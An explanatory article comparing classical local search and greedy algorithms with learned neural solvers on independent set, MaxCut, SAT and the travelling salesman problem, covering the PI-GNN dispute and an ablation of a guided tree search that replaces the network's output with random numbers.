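# Classical local search against learned solvers on independent set, MaxCut, SAT and the travelling salesman problem

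## The four problems, local search and learned solvers

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best of a finite but usually enormous number of possible arrangements, such as the shortest round for a delivery van or the largest set of meetings that do not clash. Companies and engineers solve such problems every day, mostly with algorithms designed and refined by hand over several decades. Since about 2015 researchers have also trained neural networks to solve them, and have often reported results that match or beat those of the older algorithms. Others have rerun the tests with simple classical algorithms included, and have often reached different conclusions. Most of this dispute concerns independent set, MaxCut, SAT and the travelling salesman problem.

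### The four problems

Two of the four problems, independent set and MaxCut, are questions about a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. A graph with six nodes can illustrate both. Its two hubs, U and V, are joined by an edge. The outer nodes a and b each have a single edge to U, and the outer nodes c and d each have a single edge to V, for five edges in all.

The maximum independent set problem (MIS) is to find the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them. The set {U, c, d} is independent and no other node can be added to it, but the four outer nodes form a larger independent set. Four is the maximum because an independent set that contains a hub must leave out three of the other five nodes, so it has at most three nodes.

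The goal in MaxCut is to split the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, or as much edge weight as possible if the edges are weighted. With U, c and d in one group and V, a and b in the other, all five edges cross, so no split can do better.

SAT (Boolean satisfiability) asks whether some assignment of true/false values to the variables makes every clause of a formula hold. A clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables), and it holds if at least one of them is true. For example, setting y and z to true satisfies the three clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z". If we add a fourth clause, "not y or not z", no assignment works, because the first two clauses force y to be true and the last two then require z to be both true and false. In K-SAT, every clause has K literals. The example is a 2-SAT formula. Fast algorithms exist for 2-SAT,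 but the problem becomes hard at K = 3.

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every point once. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 allow three different tours. The tour around the edge has length 4, and the other two, which each use both diagonals, have length about 4.83.

### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

MIS, MaxCut and the TSP are NP-hard, and so is K-SAT for K ≥ 3. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. Such an algorithm for any one of these problems would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP. MaxCut is also hard to approximate closely. Wayne (2005), in *Local Search*, cites a proof by Håstad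 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 16/17 (about 94%) of the maximum cut on every graph. The best guarantee on Wayne's list, by Goemans and Williamson, is about 88%.

All of this concerns the worst instances, and particular large instances can still be solved. In March 2025, William Cook, Keld Helsgaun and two colleagues finished a computation that found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no shorter one exists, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun's program LKH, a local search for tours, found a nearly optimal tour within an hour. The whole computation took roughly 44 years of processor time, spread across many cores over three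 months, and most of that time went to the proof.

NP-hardness also does not settle how hard typical instances are. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) lists as a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on random inputs from a reasonable distribution. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) recounts that in the 1980s some computer scientists suspected that NP-complete problems (roughly, the yes-or-no versions of NP-hard ones) were easy on average. Experiments with random K-SAT ended that idea. They measured the median running time of a backtracking algorithm on formulas made of random clauses of a fixed length, and found hard formulas near the satisfiability threshold, the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas stop being satisfiable. A benchmark for an NP-hard problem can therefore be easy, and a good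 score means little until one knows which instances produced it.

### Greedy construction and local search

A greedy algorithm always takes the step that looks best now, and in its constructive form it never undoes a choice. For the TSP, the obvious greedy rule is to go to the nearest unvisited point. In *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost (2018) judge this rule poor in practice. For independent sets, minimum-degree greedy repeatedly adds a node with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, then deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph (a node's degree is its number of neighbours). On the six-node graph, it picks the four outer nodes, which form the maximum independent set. A cruder rule that began with U would exclude a, b and V, and would end with {U, c, d}.

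Local search improves a complete solution by small changes. The designer chooses which changes count as one step, and a solution that no single step improves is a local optimum. If a step can only add a node, the independent set {U, c, d} is a local optimum. If a step can also remove one node and insert two, the search swaps U for a and b and reaches the maximum. For tours, a common step removes two edges and reconnects the pieces the other way round, which turns either crossing tour of the square into the short one.

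For MaxCut the simplest step is a flip, which moves one node to the other group. Suppose that all six nodes begin on the right, so that no edge crosses. Moving U to the left puts three edges in the cut. Three different flips would now add one more edge: V, c or d. If the search happens to take V, the cut grows to four edges, with both hubs on the left and the outer nodes on the right, and there the search stops. Flipping an outer node would lose its only edge from the cut, while flipping a hub would gain the edge between the hubs and lose two others. Every available flip leads down to three edges, although a cut of five exists. The way there passes through a worse solution:

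| Move | Left group | Right group | Edges in the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | U, V | a, b, c, d | 4 |
| V to the right | U | V, a, b, c, d | 3 |
| c to the left | U, c | V, a, b, d | 4 |
| d to the left | U, c, d | V, a, b | 5 |

Methods differ in how they get through the dip. Tabu search makes the best move even when it worsens the cut, and it forbids reversing a recent move for a set number of steps, which here keeps V from going straight back. Simulated annealing accepts a harmful flip with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows and as a "temperature" T falls. For a loss of one edge, the probability is e^(−1/T), or 37% at T = 1. Kernighan and Lin's method keeps flipping the best node it has not yet flipped, whether or not the cut improves, and then returns to the best split it found. On this graph it reaches a cut of five edges whichever node it flips first. The well-known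 classical solvers build on the same ideas. KaMIS, for independent sets, alternates local search with greedy steps and simplifications of the graph. WalkSAT flips variables in clauses that are currently unsatisfied, and LKH exchanges several edges of a tour at a time.

Even plain flipping guarantees that at least half of all edges cross at a local optimum. Every node there has at least as many edges that cross as edges that stay within its group, since otherwise flipping it would increase the number that cross. Adding this up over all nodes counts each edge twice, so the same inequality holds for the whole graph. Wayne gives the same argument for positive weights. Weights can make the path to a local optimum very long, however. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019) notes that flipping takes exponential time in the worst case but rarely runs into long paths in practice.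 Local optima are often a bigger problem than long paths. In *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness*, Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová (2022) describe a class of "glassy" problems, many of them random, in which methods such as simulated annealing often get stuck or need exponential time to cross barriers.

### Why learning looked promising

Bengio and colleagues imagine a delivery company in Montreal that plans a new tour every day, on the same street grid and with most of its customers downtown. The company cares only about its own TSPs, and a network trained on past instances might learn regularities that would be hard to write down as rules. The network might also be fast, because the long training happens in advance. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (2026) describes moving the work offline in this way as ideal for industries that need rapid decisions.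 Designing a good heuristic by hand also takes specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error, and Nath and Kuhnle (2023), in *Unveiling the Limits of Learned Local Search Heuristics*, name the wish to automate this process as a main reason for the field's growth.

### What a graph neural network computes

Many of these solvers use a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN keeps a vector of numbers at every node and updates all the vectors in rounds, or layers. Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, give a common form of the update, which for a node i amounts to

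new hᵢ = σ( W₁hᵢ + W₂ Σ hⱼ )

Here hᵢ is the node's current vector and the sum runs over its neighbours j. W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned parameters, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

On the six-node graph, let every vector start as the single number 1, with W₁ = 0 and W₂ = 1. After one layer, each node holds its degree, which is 1 for the outer nodes and 3 for the hubs. After two layers, it holds the sum of its neighbours' degrees, which is 3 for the outer nodes and 5 for the hubs. In general, t layers carry information across at most t edges. Since all nodes share the same parameters, a trained GNN can run on a graph of any size, and the numbering of the nodes makes no difference.

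That last property can prevent a network from finding the best cut. U and V occupy equivalent positions in the graph, so if all nodes start with the same vector, the two hubs have identical vectors after every layer. A network that reads the groups off these vectors will put both hubs on the same side, but the best cut separates them. Designers can avoid this by giving the nodes different starting vectors, such as random ones, or by having the network assign nodes to sides one at a time.

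### Five kinds of learned solver

The data needed to train a solver depends partly on the learning method. Supervised learning needs labels, which here are solutions found by another solver. Cappart and colleagues point out that producing them can require solving many hard problems first. Reinforcement learning needs only unsolved instances. The network makes a series of choices and receives a reward, which might be higher for a shorter tour. Unsupervised learning also needs no solutions. It adjusts the network's parameters to improve the score that a smooth function gives the network's output.

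Many learned solvers build a solution step by step, as a constructive greedy algorithm does, but use a learned score instead of a hand-written rule. In the usual design, which *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) describes, an encoder turns each node into a vector and a decoder assigns a probability to every possible next choice. A mask sets the probability of forbidden choices, such as a second visit to the same city, to zero. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the pointer network of Vinyals and colleagues (2015) as the first neural solver for routing. That network learned from tours that another program had computed. Bello and colleagues later trained a similar network by reinforcement learning, using tour length as the training signal instead of precomputed tours.

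Other networks output the whole solution at once. A typical output is a heatmap, which scores each node or edge by how likely it is to belong to a good solution. These scores may not describe a valid tour or independent set, so a further step converts them into one. DIFUSCO and DiffUCO both use diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a solution remains. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, note that DIFUSCO requires solved training graphs, while DiffUCO can train on unsolved ones.

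A neural network can also choose the moves in a local search. ECO-DQN, a MaxCut solver by Barrett and colleagues, starts with every node assigned to one of two sides, then flips one node at a time and can reverse earlier flips. Like most solvers of this type, it learns by reinforcement on graphs that have not been solved beforehand.

A learned model can also play a more modest role, guiding a classical search that is otherwise unchanged. NeuroLKH, for example, replaces the rule LKH uses to shortlist promising edges. Such a model can be trained on solved instances or on the recorded decisions of a slower method. For example, branch and bound, an exact method that splits a problem into ever smaller cases, has an effective but slow rule for choosing the next split. Bengio and colleagues review several models that learn to imitate this rule faster.

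The remaining kind of solver has no training set, because it is fitted afresh to each instance. In PI-GNN, the physics-inspired network that Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber published in 2022, the loss function is a smooth version of the problem's objective, and the training run is itself the search for a solution. *LM-GRASP* (2026) applies the idea to language models, using solutions generated for the target instance as the training text. Such solvers need no labels from elsewhere, but their training time cannot be spread over many instances. Cappart and colleagues remark that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s also mostly handled one instance at a time, and suggest that this may explain their limited success.

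The same network can belong to two kinds of solver. DIFUSCO's heatmap, for example, can go straight into a greedy decoder or guide a local search. *FrontierCO* (2025) also distinguishes all of these neural solvers from "symbolic" ones, in which a learning system, often a language model, writes a program that solves the problem.

### Measures of quality and random test graphs

The approximation ratio is the value of the solution found divided by the best known value or by a proven bound. The stuck MaxCut search above has a ratio of 4/5, or 0.8. Nath and Kuhnle divide by the best known value, which is common when nobody has proved the optimum. For tours, most authors report the optimality gap, which is the percentage by which a tour is longer than the optimal or best known one. The crossing tours of the square have a gap of about 21%. Helsgaun's first tour of the Korean bars took 15,399,990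 seconds of walking against an optimum of 15,386,177, a gap of 0.09%. The two measures have different baselines. A MaxCut ratio of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because a random split cuts half the edges of any graph on average and so has an average ratio of at least 0.5.

Many of the test graphs come from three random families. In a d-regular random graph, every node has exactly d randomly chosen neighbours. An Erdős-Rényi graph places its edges uniformly at random, either with a fixed probability for each pair of nodes or with a fixed total; Wu and colleagues use nd/2 edges for n nodes, so that the average degree is d. A Barabási-Albert graph grows one node at a time. Each new node connects to m existing nodes and is more likely to connect to those that already have many neighbours, which produces a few large hubs and an average degree of about 2m. At the start of a greedy run,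 all nodes in a regular graph have the same degree, while the high degree of the hubs in a Barabási-Albert graph marks them as poor candidates for an independent set. For a solver trained on one family, or on small graphs, instances from another family or larger graphs are out-of-distribution, and Bengio and colleagues warn that learned models tend to have more difficulty with such instances.

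## A physics-inspired network against minimum-degree greedy on independent sets

Random regular graphs were the main large-scale test for PI-GNN, the network that trains afresh on every instance. In *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021) reported that it "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and scales to problems with millions of variables. Nature Machine Intelligence published the paper in 2022. Later that year, two physicists in Rome found that minimum-degree greedy, an algorithm of a few lines, gave larger independent sets than PI-GNN in far less time.

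### How PI-GNN works

PI-GNN starts from a cost function over variables xᵢ that are each 0 or 1, in which no term multiplies more than two variables. For independent set, xᵢ = 1 means that node i is in the set, and the cost is

H = − Σ xᵢ + P Σ xᵢxⱼ

where the first sum runs over all nodes and the second over all edges. Each selected node lowers the cost by 1, and each edge with both ends selected raises it by the penalty P, which Schuetz and colleagues set to 2. On the six-node graph of the previous section, the four outer nodes have a cost of −4, the set {U, c, d} has a cost of −3, and selecting all six nodes costs −6 + 2·5 = 4. Any P above 1 guarantees that the cheapest selection is an independent set, because dropping one end of a violated edge gives up 1 and saves at least P.

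For MaxCut, xᵢ gives the group that node i belongs to, and the cost is a sum over edges:

H = Σ (2xᵢxⱼ − xᵢ − xⱼ)

An edge contributes −1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the cost is minus the size of the cut. In a weighted graph, each edge's term is multiplied by its weight.

Gradient descent cannot work on variables that can only be 0 or 1, so the method replaces each xᵢ with a value pᵢ between 0 and 1. A two-layer graph neural network produces these values. Each node starts with a random vector, so the two hubs of the six-node graph can get different values. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on this one graph, for up to about 100,000 steps. For independent set, the derivative of the loss with respect to pᵢ is −1 + P Σ pⱼ, where the sum runs over the neighbours j of i. With P = 2, training therefore pushes a node's value up when its neighbours'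 values add up to less than 1/2, and down when they add up to more.

When training stops, the program rounds every pᵢ to 0 or 1. If both ends of an edge are selected, which Schuetz and colleagues rarely saw, a repair step removes one of them. They allowed up to five runs per graph from different random starts and repeated a run only when its result was obviously poor.

For independent sets, the claim about existing solvers rests on a comparison with only one solver, the Boppana-Halldórsson algorithm from the Python library NetworkX, on graphs of up to a few hundred nodes. PI-GNN found sets of similar or larger size, and the running time of Boppana-Halldórsson grew roughly as n^2.9 for n nodes. On graphs of 10,000 to a million nodes, the paper compares PI-GNN only with theoretical upper bounds. PI-GNN selected 41.6% of the nodes at degree 3, where the bound is 45.5%, and 33.8% at degree 5,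 where the bound is 38.4%.

### Minimum-degree greedy

Minimum-degree greedy needs no cost function, training or repair:

```
S ← empty set
while the graph still has nodes:
    v ← a node with the fewest remaining neighbours
    add v to S
    delete v and all its neighbours from the graph
return S
```

In a regular graph the first choice is arbitrary, but degrees become informative after the first deletions. The corners of a cube form a small 3-regular graph. If we label the corners 000 to 111, edges join the labels that differ in one digit, and greedy runs as follows:

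| Step | Remaining nodes and their degrees | Chosen | Deleted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight have degree 3 | 000 | 001, 010, 100 |
| 2 | 011, 101 and 110 have degree 1; 111 has degree 3 | 011 | 111 |
| 3 | 101 and 110 have degree 0 | 101 | none |
| 4 | 110 has degree 0 | 110 | none |

The resulting set has four nodes, the maximum. A greedy algorithm that chose nodes at random would pick 111 in the second step one time in four, and would then end with only two nodes. *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms* (2026) describes both dynamic and static versions of degree greedy. The static version ranks nodes by their original degree. All nodes in a regular graph have the same degree, so the static version does no better than random choice.

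### The comment of Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran minimum-degree greedy on random regular graphs of degree 3 and 5, as Schuetz and colleagues had with PI-GNN. Greedy found larger sets than PI-GNN at both degrees, by about 6% at degree 5. Its running time grew as n^1.15, compared with about n^1.7 for PI-GNN, and it was more than 10,000 times faster at a million nodes.

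The comparison of times is less precise than the comparison of sizes. The greedy times come from a MacBook Pro, while the PI-GNN times come from GPU hardware and were read off a figure in the original paper. The PI-GNN times also include the repair step, and Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi wrongly assumed that this step was quick and that the network took most of the time. None of this affects the set sizes, and a factor of 10,000 is too large for a difference in hardware to explain, particularly when the slower program ran on the GPU.

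Greedy is also a weak opponent by the standards of the field. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi call it a "minimal benchmark" and list three stronger methods. In simulated annealing, the harmful moves are now removals of nodes. Parallel tempering runs several such searches at different temperatures and lets them swap places, so that a search that is stuck at a low temperature can move to a higher one and loosen up. In reinforced belief propagation, the nodes exchange estimates of how likely each is to be in the set, and a feedback term slowly drives these estimates to 0 or 1. The ratios below use the theoretical upper bounds as the denominator:

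| Method | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PI-GNN, original version | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Minimum-degree greedy | about 0.95 | about 0.93 |
| Simulated annealing, parallel tempering | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Reinforced belief propagation | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| Predicted optimum | 0.990 | 0.987 |

The predicted optimum comes from a statistical physics calculation that researchers trust for problems of this kind, although it is not a proof. If it is right, the upper bounds are about 1% too high, and the best classical methods come within 1% of the largest possible set. PI-GNN fell short by about 8% at degree 3 and 11% at degree 5.

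### Why degree 16 matters

If several standard methods come this close to the optimum, the test is a poor measure of how a solver handles hard problems. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argue that random regular graphs are probably easy below degree 16. They base this on *The hard-core model on random graphs revisited* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2013), which studies how the independent sets of such a graph are arranged.

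Two independent sets are neighbours if they differ in only a few nodes. When the sets are small, a chain of neighbours connects almost any two of them. Large sets form separate clusters, with no such chain from one cluster to another. A local search that starts in the wrong cluster would have to remove many nodes before it could reach a better one. According to Barbier and colleagues, this separation begins continuously below degree 16 and abruptly above it, where the clusters are far apart as soon as they appear. The exact boundary is uncertain because the numbers at degree 16 were too close to tell which kind of transition occurs there.

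Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi proposed testing at degrees 20 and 100 because reference results for both already existed. Their earlier paper, *Monte Carlo algorithms are very effective in finding the largest independent set* (2019), reports how large a set each classical method could find at those degrees. Degree 20 is just past the boundary, while degree 100 is well inside the abrupt regime.

Those measurements support the choice of degree 100 better than they support the argument about clusters. At degree 20, clusters appear once a set contains 18.3% of the nodes. Greedy stops at 17.4%, but simulated annealing reaches 19.4%, close to the predicted maximum of 19.5%. Annealing also passes the clustering point at degree 100, and Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi concluded that this point matters little for good algorithms. Greedy gets gradually worse as the degree rises, with no sudden failure at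 degree 16. It finds about 96% of the predicted maximum at degree 3, 94% at degree 5, 89% at degree 20 and 85% at degree 100. Degree 20 is hard for greedy but fairly easy for annealing. At degree 100, even parallel tempering, the best method in the study, falls about 2.5% short of the predicted maximum.

The gap becomes much wider at very large degrees. *On independent sets in random graphs* (2010) explains that greedy finds sets containing about (ln d)/d of the nodes, roughly half the maximum, and that no known polynomial-time algorithm beats this by a constant factor. Gamarnik and others have tried to explain this barrier. Degree 100 is still far from the large-degree limit, since greedy reaches 85% there.

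### The reply

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, objected that the comment had singled out one problem on sparse graphs, where one would expect greedy to do well. They also reported that replacing the original network with GraphSAGE, another standard design, and increasing the penalty P from 2 to 10 raised the ratio at degree 3 to about 0.947, matching greedy. They acknowledged that a small gap might remain at degree 5, and suggested that further tuning would close it.

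This is a real improvement for a change of a few lines, but it brings the network level with the minimal benchmark on the easier of two easy tests, where annealing reaches 0.984. The complaint about sparse graphs is also awkward, because the original authors chose these graphs and based their large-scale results for independent sets on them. They explain that regular graphs are convenient for large experiments and for comparisons with theory. That is a good reason to use them, but a solver that loses to greedy on these graphs does not match existing solvers on them.

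For dense graphs, the reply cites its authors' earlier work on graph colouring, in which PI-GNN showed potential to outperform greedy algorithms. Colouring is a different problem, so those results do not show how PI-GNN performs on dense independent-set instances. *Binarizing Physics-Inspired GNNs for Combinatorial Optimization* (Krutský, Šír and colleagues, 2025) tested such instances directly, on graphs of 1,000 nodes, with 20 graphs for each degree and the best of five runs on each. PI-GNN found sets of about 422 nodes at degree 3 and 346 at degree 5. It returned the empty set at degree 10, where the predicted maximum is about 281 nodes, and at every higher degree tested, up to 50.

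The derivative given earlier helps to explain why the original PI-GNN collapses on dense graphs. If all values start near 1/2 and P = 2, the derivative at every node is about d − 1, which is 2 at degree 3 and 49 at degree 50. Training therefore pushes all values towards zero, and pushes much harder on dense graphs. Once the values are near zero, the derivative changes sign and should bring some of them back up, but the function that squeezes the network's output into the range from 0 to 1 is almost flat there, so little of this signal reaches the weights. Krutský and colleagues saw the same thing when they tracked the values during training on MaxCut. All values first dropped towards zero, and some then recovered on sparse graphs, but none did on dense graphs.

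The reply's point about running time is stronger. Schuetz and colleagues traced the n^1.7 growth to an inefficient repair step that took time quadratic in the number of selected nodes. With a simpler routine, the total time grew as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for greedy. They also stress that a network updates all nodes in parallel, while greedy selects them one at a time.

A better exponent still does not make the network faster than greedy at any size people use. If PI-GNN were still 100 times slower than greedy at a million nodes, it would catch up at around 500 billion nodes at these growth rates. Slower-than-linear growth cannot continue to that size, because each training step visits every edge; it probably reflects spare capacity on the GPU. The reply adds that parallel tempering is typically limited to about 10,000 variables, but Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi's 2019 study used it on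 graphs of up to 100,000 nodes. The billion-node graphs the reply mentions come from a paper on distributed network training, not from a solved optimisation problem.

Another valid objection is that real networks have hubs and other structure that random regular graphs lack, which limits what anyone can conclude from this exchange. This may not help PI-GNN, though, because hubs should suit minimum-degree greedy, which chooses nodes by degree.

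Finally, Schuetz and colleagues write, "We do not claim to outperform all heuristics." This position is sensible, but much weaker than the abstract of the original paper suggests. Boppana-Halldórsson is an established and widely used baseline, as they argue, but a reader choosing a program for a large graph needs a comparison with the fast ones. Stefan Boettcher raised a similar objection to the MaxCut results in a comment published alongside this one.

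In *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, Min and Gomes (2026) defend learned solvers more generally. They argue that greedy algorithms are strongest where good local choices already add up to a good solution, so losing to greedy there reflects the structure of the problem rather than a general failure of learning. Their own experiments are on the travelling salesman problem, where their network beats nearest-neighbour greedy. For independent sets, their argument suggests testing learned solvers on higher-degree graphs, where greedy is weaker.

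### Later variants on the harder degrees

Krutský and colleagues tried seven modifications of PI-GNN. Some force the output to be exactly 0 or 1 during training, and others change the penalty for neighbouring nodes. The modification that works best at high degrees replaces the product pᵢpⱼ with max(pᵢ + pⱼ − 1, 0), which is zero unless the two values add up to more than 1. It found about 189 nodes at degree 10, 85 at degree 20 and 11 at degree 50, where the predicted maxima are about 281, 195 and 110. These sets are no longer empty, but at degree 20 even a greedy algorithm that picks nodes at random would find about 150.

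A different modification worked far better. Ichikawa (2023), in *Controlling Continuous Relaxation for Combinatorial Optimization*, added the term

γ Σ (1 − (2pᵢ − 1)²)

to the cost and raised γ slowly during training, from −20 to above zero. The bracket equals 1 when pᵢ is 1/2 and 0 when pᵢ is 0 or 1. While γ is negative, the term rewards undecided values and keeps the network from collapsing to zero. Once γ is positive, it punishes them, so the values end up at 0 or 1 and rounding has nothing left to do. The idea resembles simulated annealing, with γ in the role of the temperature. Ichikawa calls the result CRA-PI-GNN and presents it as overcoming the limitations that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had pointed out.

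Ichikawa compared it with other learned solvers and two greedy algorithms at degrees 20 and 100, on graphs of 10,000 nodes. The stronger classical methods were missing from that comparison, but the 2019 study by Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi supplies them. The table divides all results by the same predicted maximum:

| Method | Degree 20 | Degree 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PI-GNN, original network | 0.000 | 0.000 |
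| PI-GNN with GraphSAGE | 0.745 | 0.000 |
| Random greedy | 0.776 | 0.663 |
| Minimum-degree greedy | 0.891 | 0.848 |
| CRA-PI-GNN with GraphSAGE | 0.963 | 0.924 |
| Reinforced belief propagation | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.994 | 0.960 |
| Parallel tempering | 0.998 | 0.975 |

The two studies used graphs of different sizes, and the parallel tempering figures are extrapolations from how quickly its running time grew. The annealing figures are averages over 100 graphs of 50,000 nodes, with a very slow schedule. These differences are unlikely to change the ranking of the methods. CRA-PI-GNN clearly beats greedy on the tests that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi proposed, which the original PI-GNN could not do. It is still about 3 to 4 percentage points behind simulated annealing.

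One practical advantage of CRA-PI-GNN is that its running time hardly depends on graph density. On Erdős-Rényi graphs of 1,000 nodes, it took about 100 seconds whether the edge probability was 5% or 40%. KaMIS took between 100 seconds and the limit of 1,000, and in most cases found sets that were 3 to 10% larger. Ichikawa does not say what KaMIS had found after the first 100 seconds, so the trade-off between speed and set size is hard to judge. On graphs of 9,000 to 11,000 nodes, CRA-PI-GNN reached 96.3% of the KaMIS result in about an hour, while the sampling-based solver iSCO reached 99.0% in under ten minutes.

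It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on using a neural network. *Optimization by Parallel Quasi-Quantum Annealing with Gradient-Based Sampling* (2024) drops the network and applies gradients and annealing directly to the relaxed variables. It reports that this method balances speed and solution quality better than the learned solvers it was compared with on standard independent-set benchmarks.

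## A guided tree search for independent sets with its network replaced by random numbers

PI-GNN relies almost entirely on its network. Many other learned solvers combine a network with classical algorithms, and a good result from such a hybrid does not show which part produced it. In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) tested a well-known hybrid for independent sets by replacing its network's output with random numbers. They concluded that the network contributed nothing useful and that the good results came from the hybrid's classical parts.

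### How the guided tree search works

Li, Chen and Koltun (2018), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Networks and Guided Tree Search*, trained a graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN, to estimate how likely each node is to belong to a maximum independent set. They trained it on 38,000 satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from the SATLIB benchmark collection, which they converted into graphs of about 1,200 nodes. Each literal in each clause becomes a node. Edges join literals in the same clause, and each variable to its negation in other clauses. An independent set can therefore contain at most one literal per clause and never both a variable and its negation, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some independent set has one node for every clause. For example, the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z" give a six-node graph in which the two copies of y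 and the node z form an independent set of three. The SATLIB formulas come with known solutions, so Li and colleagues did not need another solver to produce the training labels.

A graph can have several maximum independent sets, which can be a problem for a network that outputs a single score per node. In a square, either pair of opposite corners is a maximum set, and a network trained on both answers would give every corner a score of 1/2. Li and colleagues therefore had the network output 32 sets of scores, called probability maps, and based the training loss only on the map closest to the known solution, which lets different maps specialise in different solutions. This does not help with the square, because its corners are interchangeable, like the two hubs of the six-node graph, and get equal scores in every map.

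The solver keeps a queue of partial solutions, which at first contains only the untouched graph, and repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Take a random partial solution from the queue.
2. Run the network on the undecided part of the graph to get 32 maps.
3. For each map, go through the nodes from the highest score to the lowest, adding each node to the set and ruling out its neighbours. Stop at the first node that is already ruled out.
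4. Return the unfinished solutions to the queue and keep the best finished one.

On a graph of 1,000 nodes, this search generated up to 100,000 different solutions in ten minutes on a desktop computer. Classical graph reductions shrink the graph before the search, and a classical local search improves the finished solutions by swapping one selected node for two others.

### Taking a node with a single neighbour

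A graph reduction makes the graph smaller without losing the chance of finding a maximum independent set. The simplest rule is that a node with a single neighbour can always be added to the set. Suppose v's only neighbour is u. A maximum independent set that omits v must contain u, since otherwise v could be added to it. Replacing u with v keeps the set independent and the same size, because v has no other neighbour. Some maximum independent set therefore contains v, so the solver can take v and delete both nodes from the graph.

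This rule and the simpler one of taking any node without neighbours are enough to solve the six-node graph from the first section. The outer node a has only the neighbour U, so the solver takes a and deletes U. Now b has no neighbours, so the solver takes it too. The node c has only the neighbour V, so the solver takes c and deletes V, then takes d, which has no neighbours left. The result is the four outer nodes, a proven maximum, and the solver finds it without needing the network.

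Minimum-degree greedy would make the same choices here. When no safe choice remains, greedy keeps picking nodes anyway, while a solver with reductions passes the remaining graph, called the kernel, to its search. The single-neighbour rule cannot start on the cube, where every corner has three neighbours. Other rules cover more cases. For example, if a node has exactly two neighbours and they are not joined to each other, the solver can merge all three into one node and decide later whether to take the middle node or both neighbours. Reductions tend to work best on sparse graphs with many low-degree nodes.

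### The results reported in 2018

The hybrid solved all 1,000 test formulas from SATLIB, with a median time of 11 seconds. ReduMIS, the KaMIS variant with the most reductions, also solved all of them, in 48 seconds. The logic solver Z3, which worked on the formulas directly, took 0.01 seconds. On ten social networks and three citation networks, the hybrid and ReduMIS found sets of the same size, probably the maximum, so those results don't show which solver is better. The best evidence for the hybrid comes from 40 synthetic clique problems designed to be hard, which Li and colleagues converted to independent-set problems. The hybrid solved 62.5% of them and ReduMIS solved 25%.

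Other results in the same paper show that classical parts can easily hide the quality of a learned one. S2V-DQN, an earlier reinforcement-learning solver that picks one node at a time, found sets of 413.8 nodes on average on SATLIB, compared with 404.0 for a simple greedy algorithm. When Li and colleagues added reductions and local search to both, the averages rose to 425.0 and 424.8, against a maximum of 426.9. The learned solver's lead shrank from almost ten nodes to less than 0.2.

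### Random numbers in place of the network

Böther and colleagues built an open-source benchmark suite that runs learned and classical independent-set solvers through a common interface, for weighted and unweighted graphs. They also reimplemented the guided tree search and described flaws in the original code. They compared both versions with KaMIS and with Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, on small and large graphs, both synthetic and real-world. The classical solvers were often faster and found sets of similar size.

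For the ablation, they switched parts of the tree search on and off in different combinations. In two of these, one with all the classical parts off and one with all of them on, they also replaced the network's probability maps with random numbers, so step 3 of the search went through the nodes in random order. They found that random numbers could replace the network, and concluded that it had not learned a meaningful representation of the solution. In their view, the tree search depends on techniques such as graph reduction.

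This result makes sense because the search generates thousands of solutions, improves them and keeps only the best. A random order provides plenty of variety. It also takes very little time to compute, so the search can try more solutions in the same time.

A separate set of experiments also suggests that the classical parts matter a great deal. Ahn, Seo and Shin (2020), in *Learning What to Defer for Maximum Independent Sets*, ran the guided tree search with and without reductions and local search, and compared it with their own reinforcement-learning solver, LwD. These are some of the average set sizes they report:

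| Graphs | Tree search alone | With reductions and local search | LwD alone | LwD with local search | KaMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős-Rényi, 100–200 nodes | 24.94 | 27.95 | 27.67 | 27.95 | 27.95 |
| Erdős-Rényi, 400–500 nodes | 33.46 | 39.43 | 38.29 | 39.81 | 39.61 |
| SATLIB | 418.1 | 426.7 | 424.8 | 426.7 | 426.9 |

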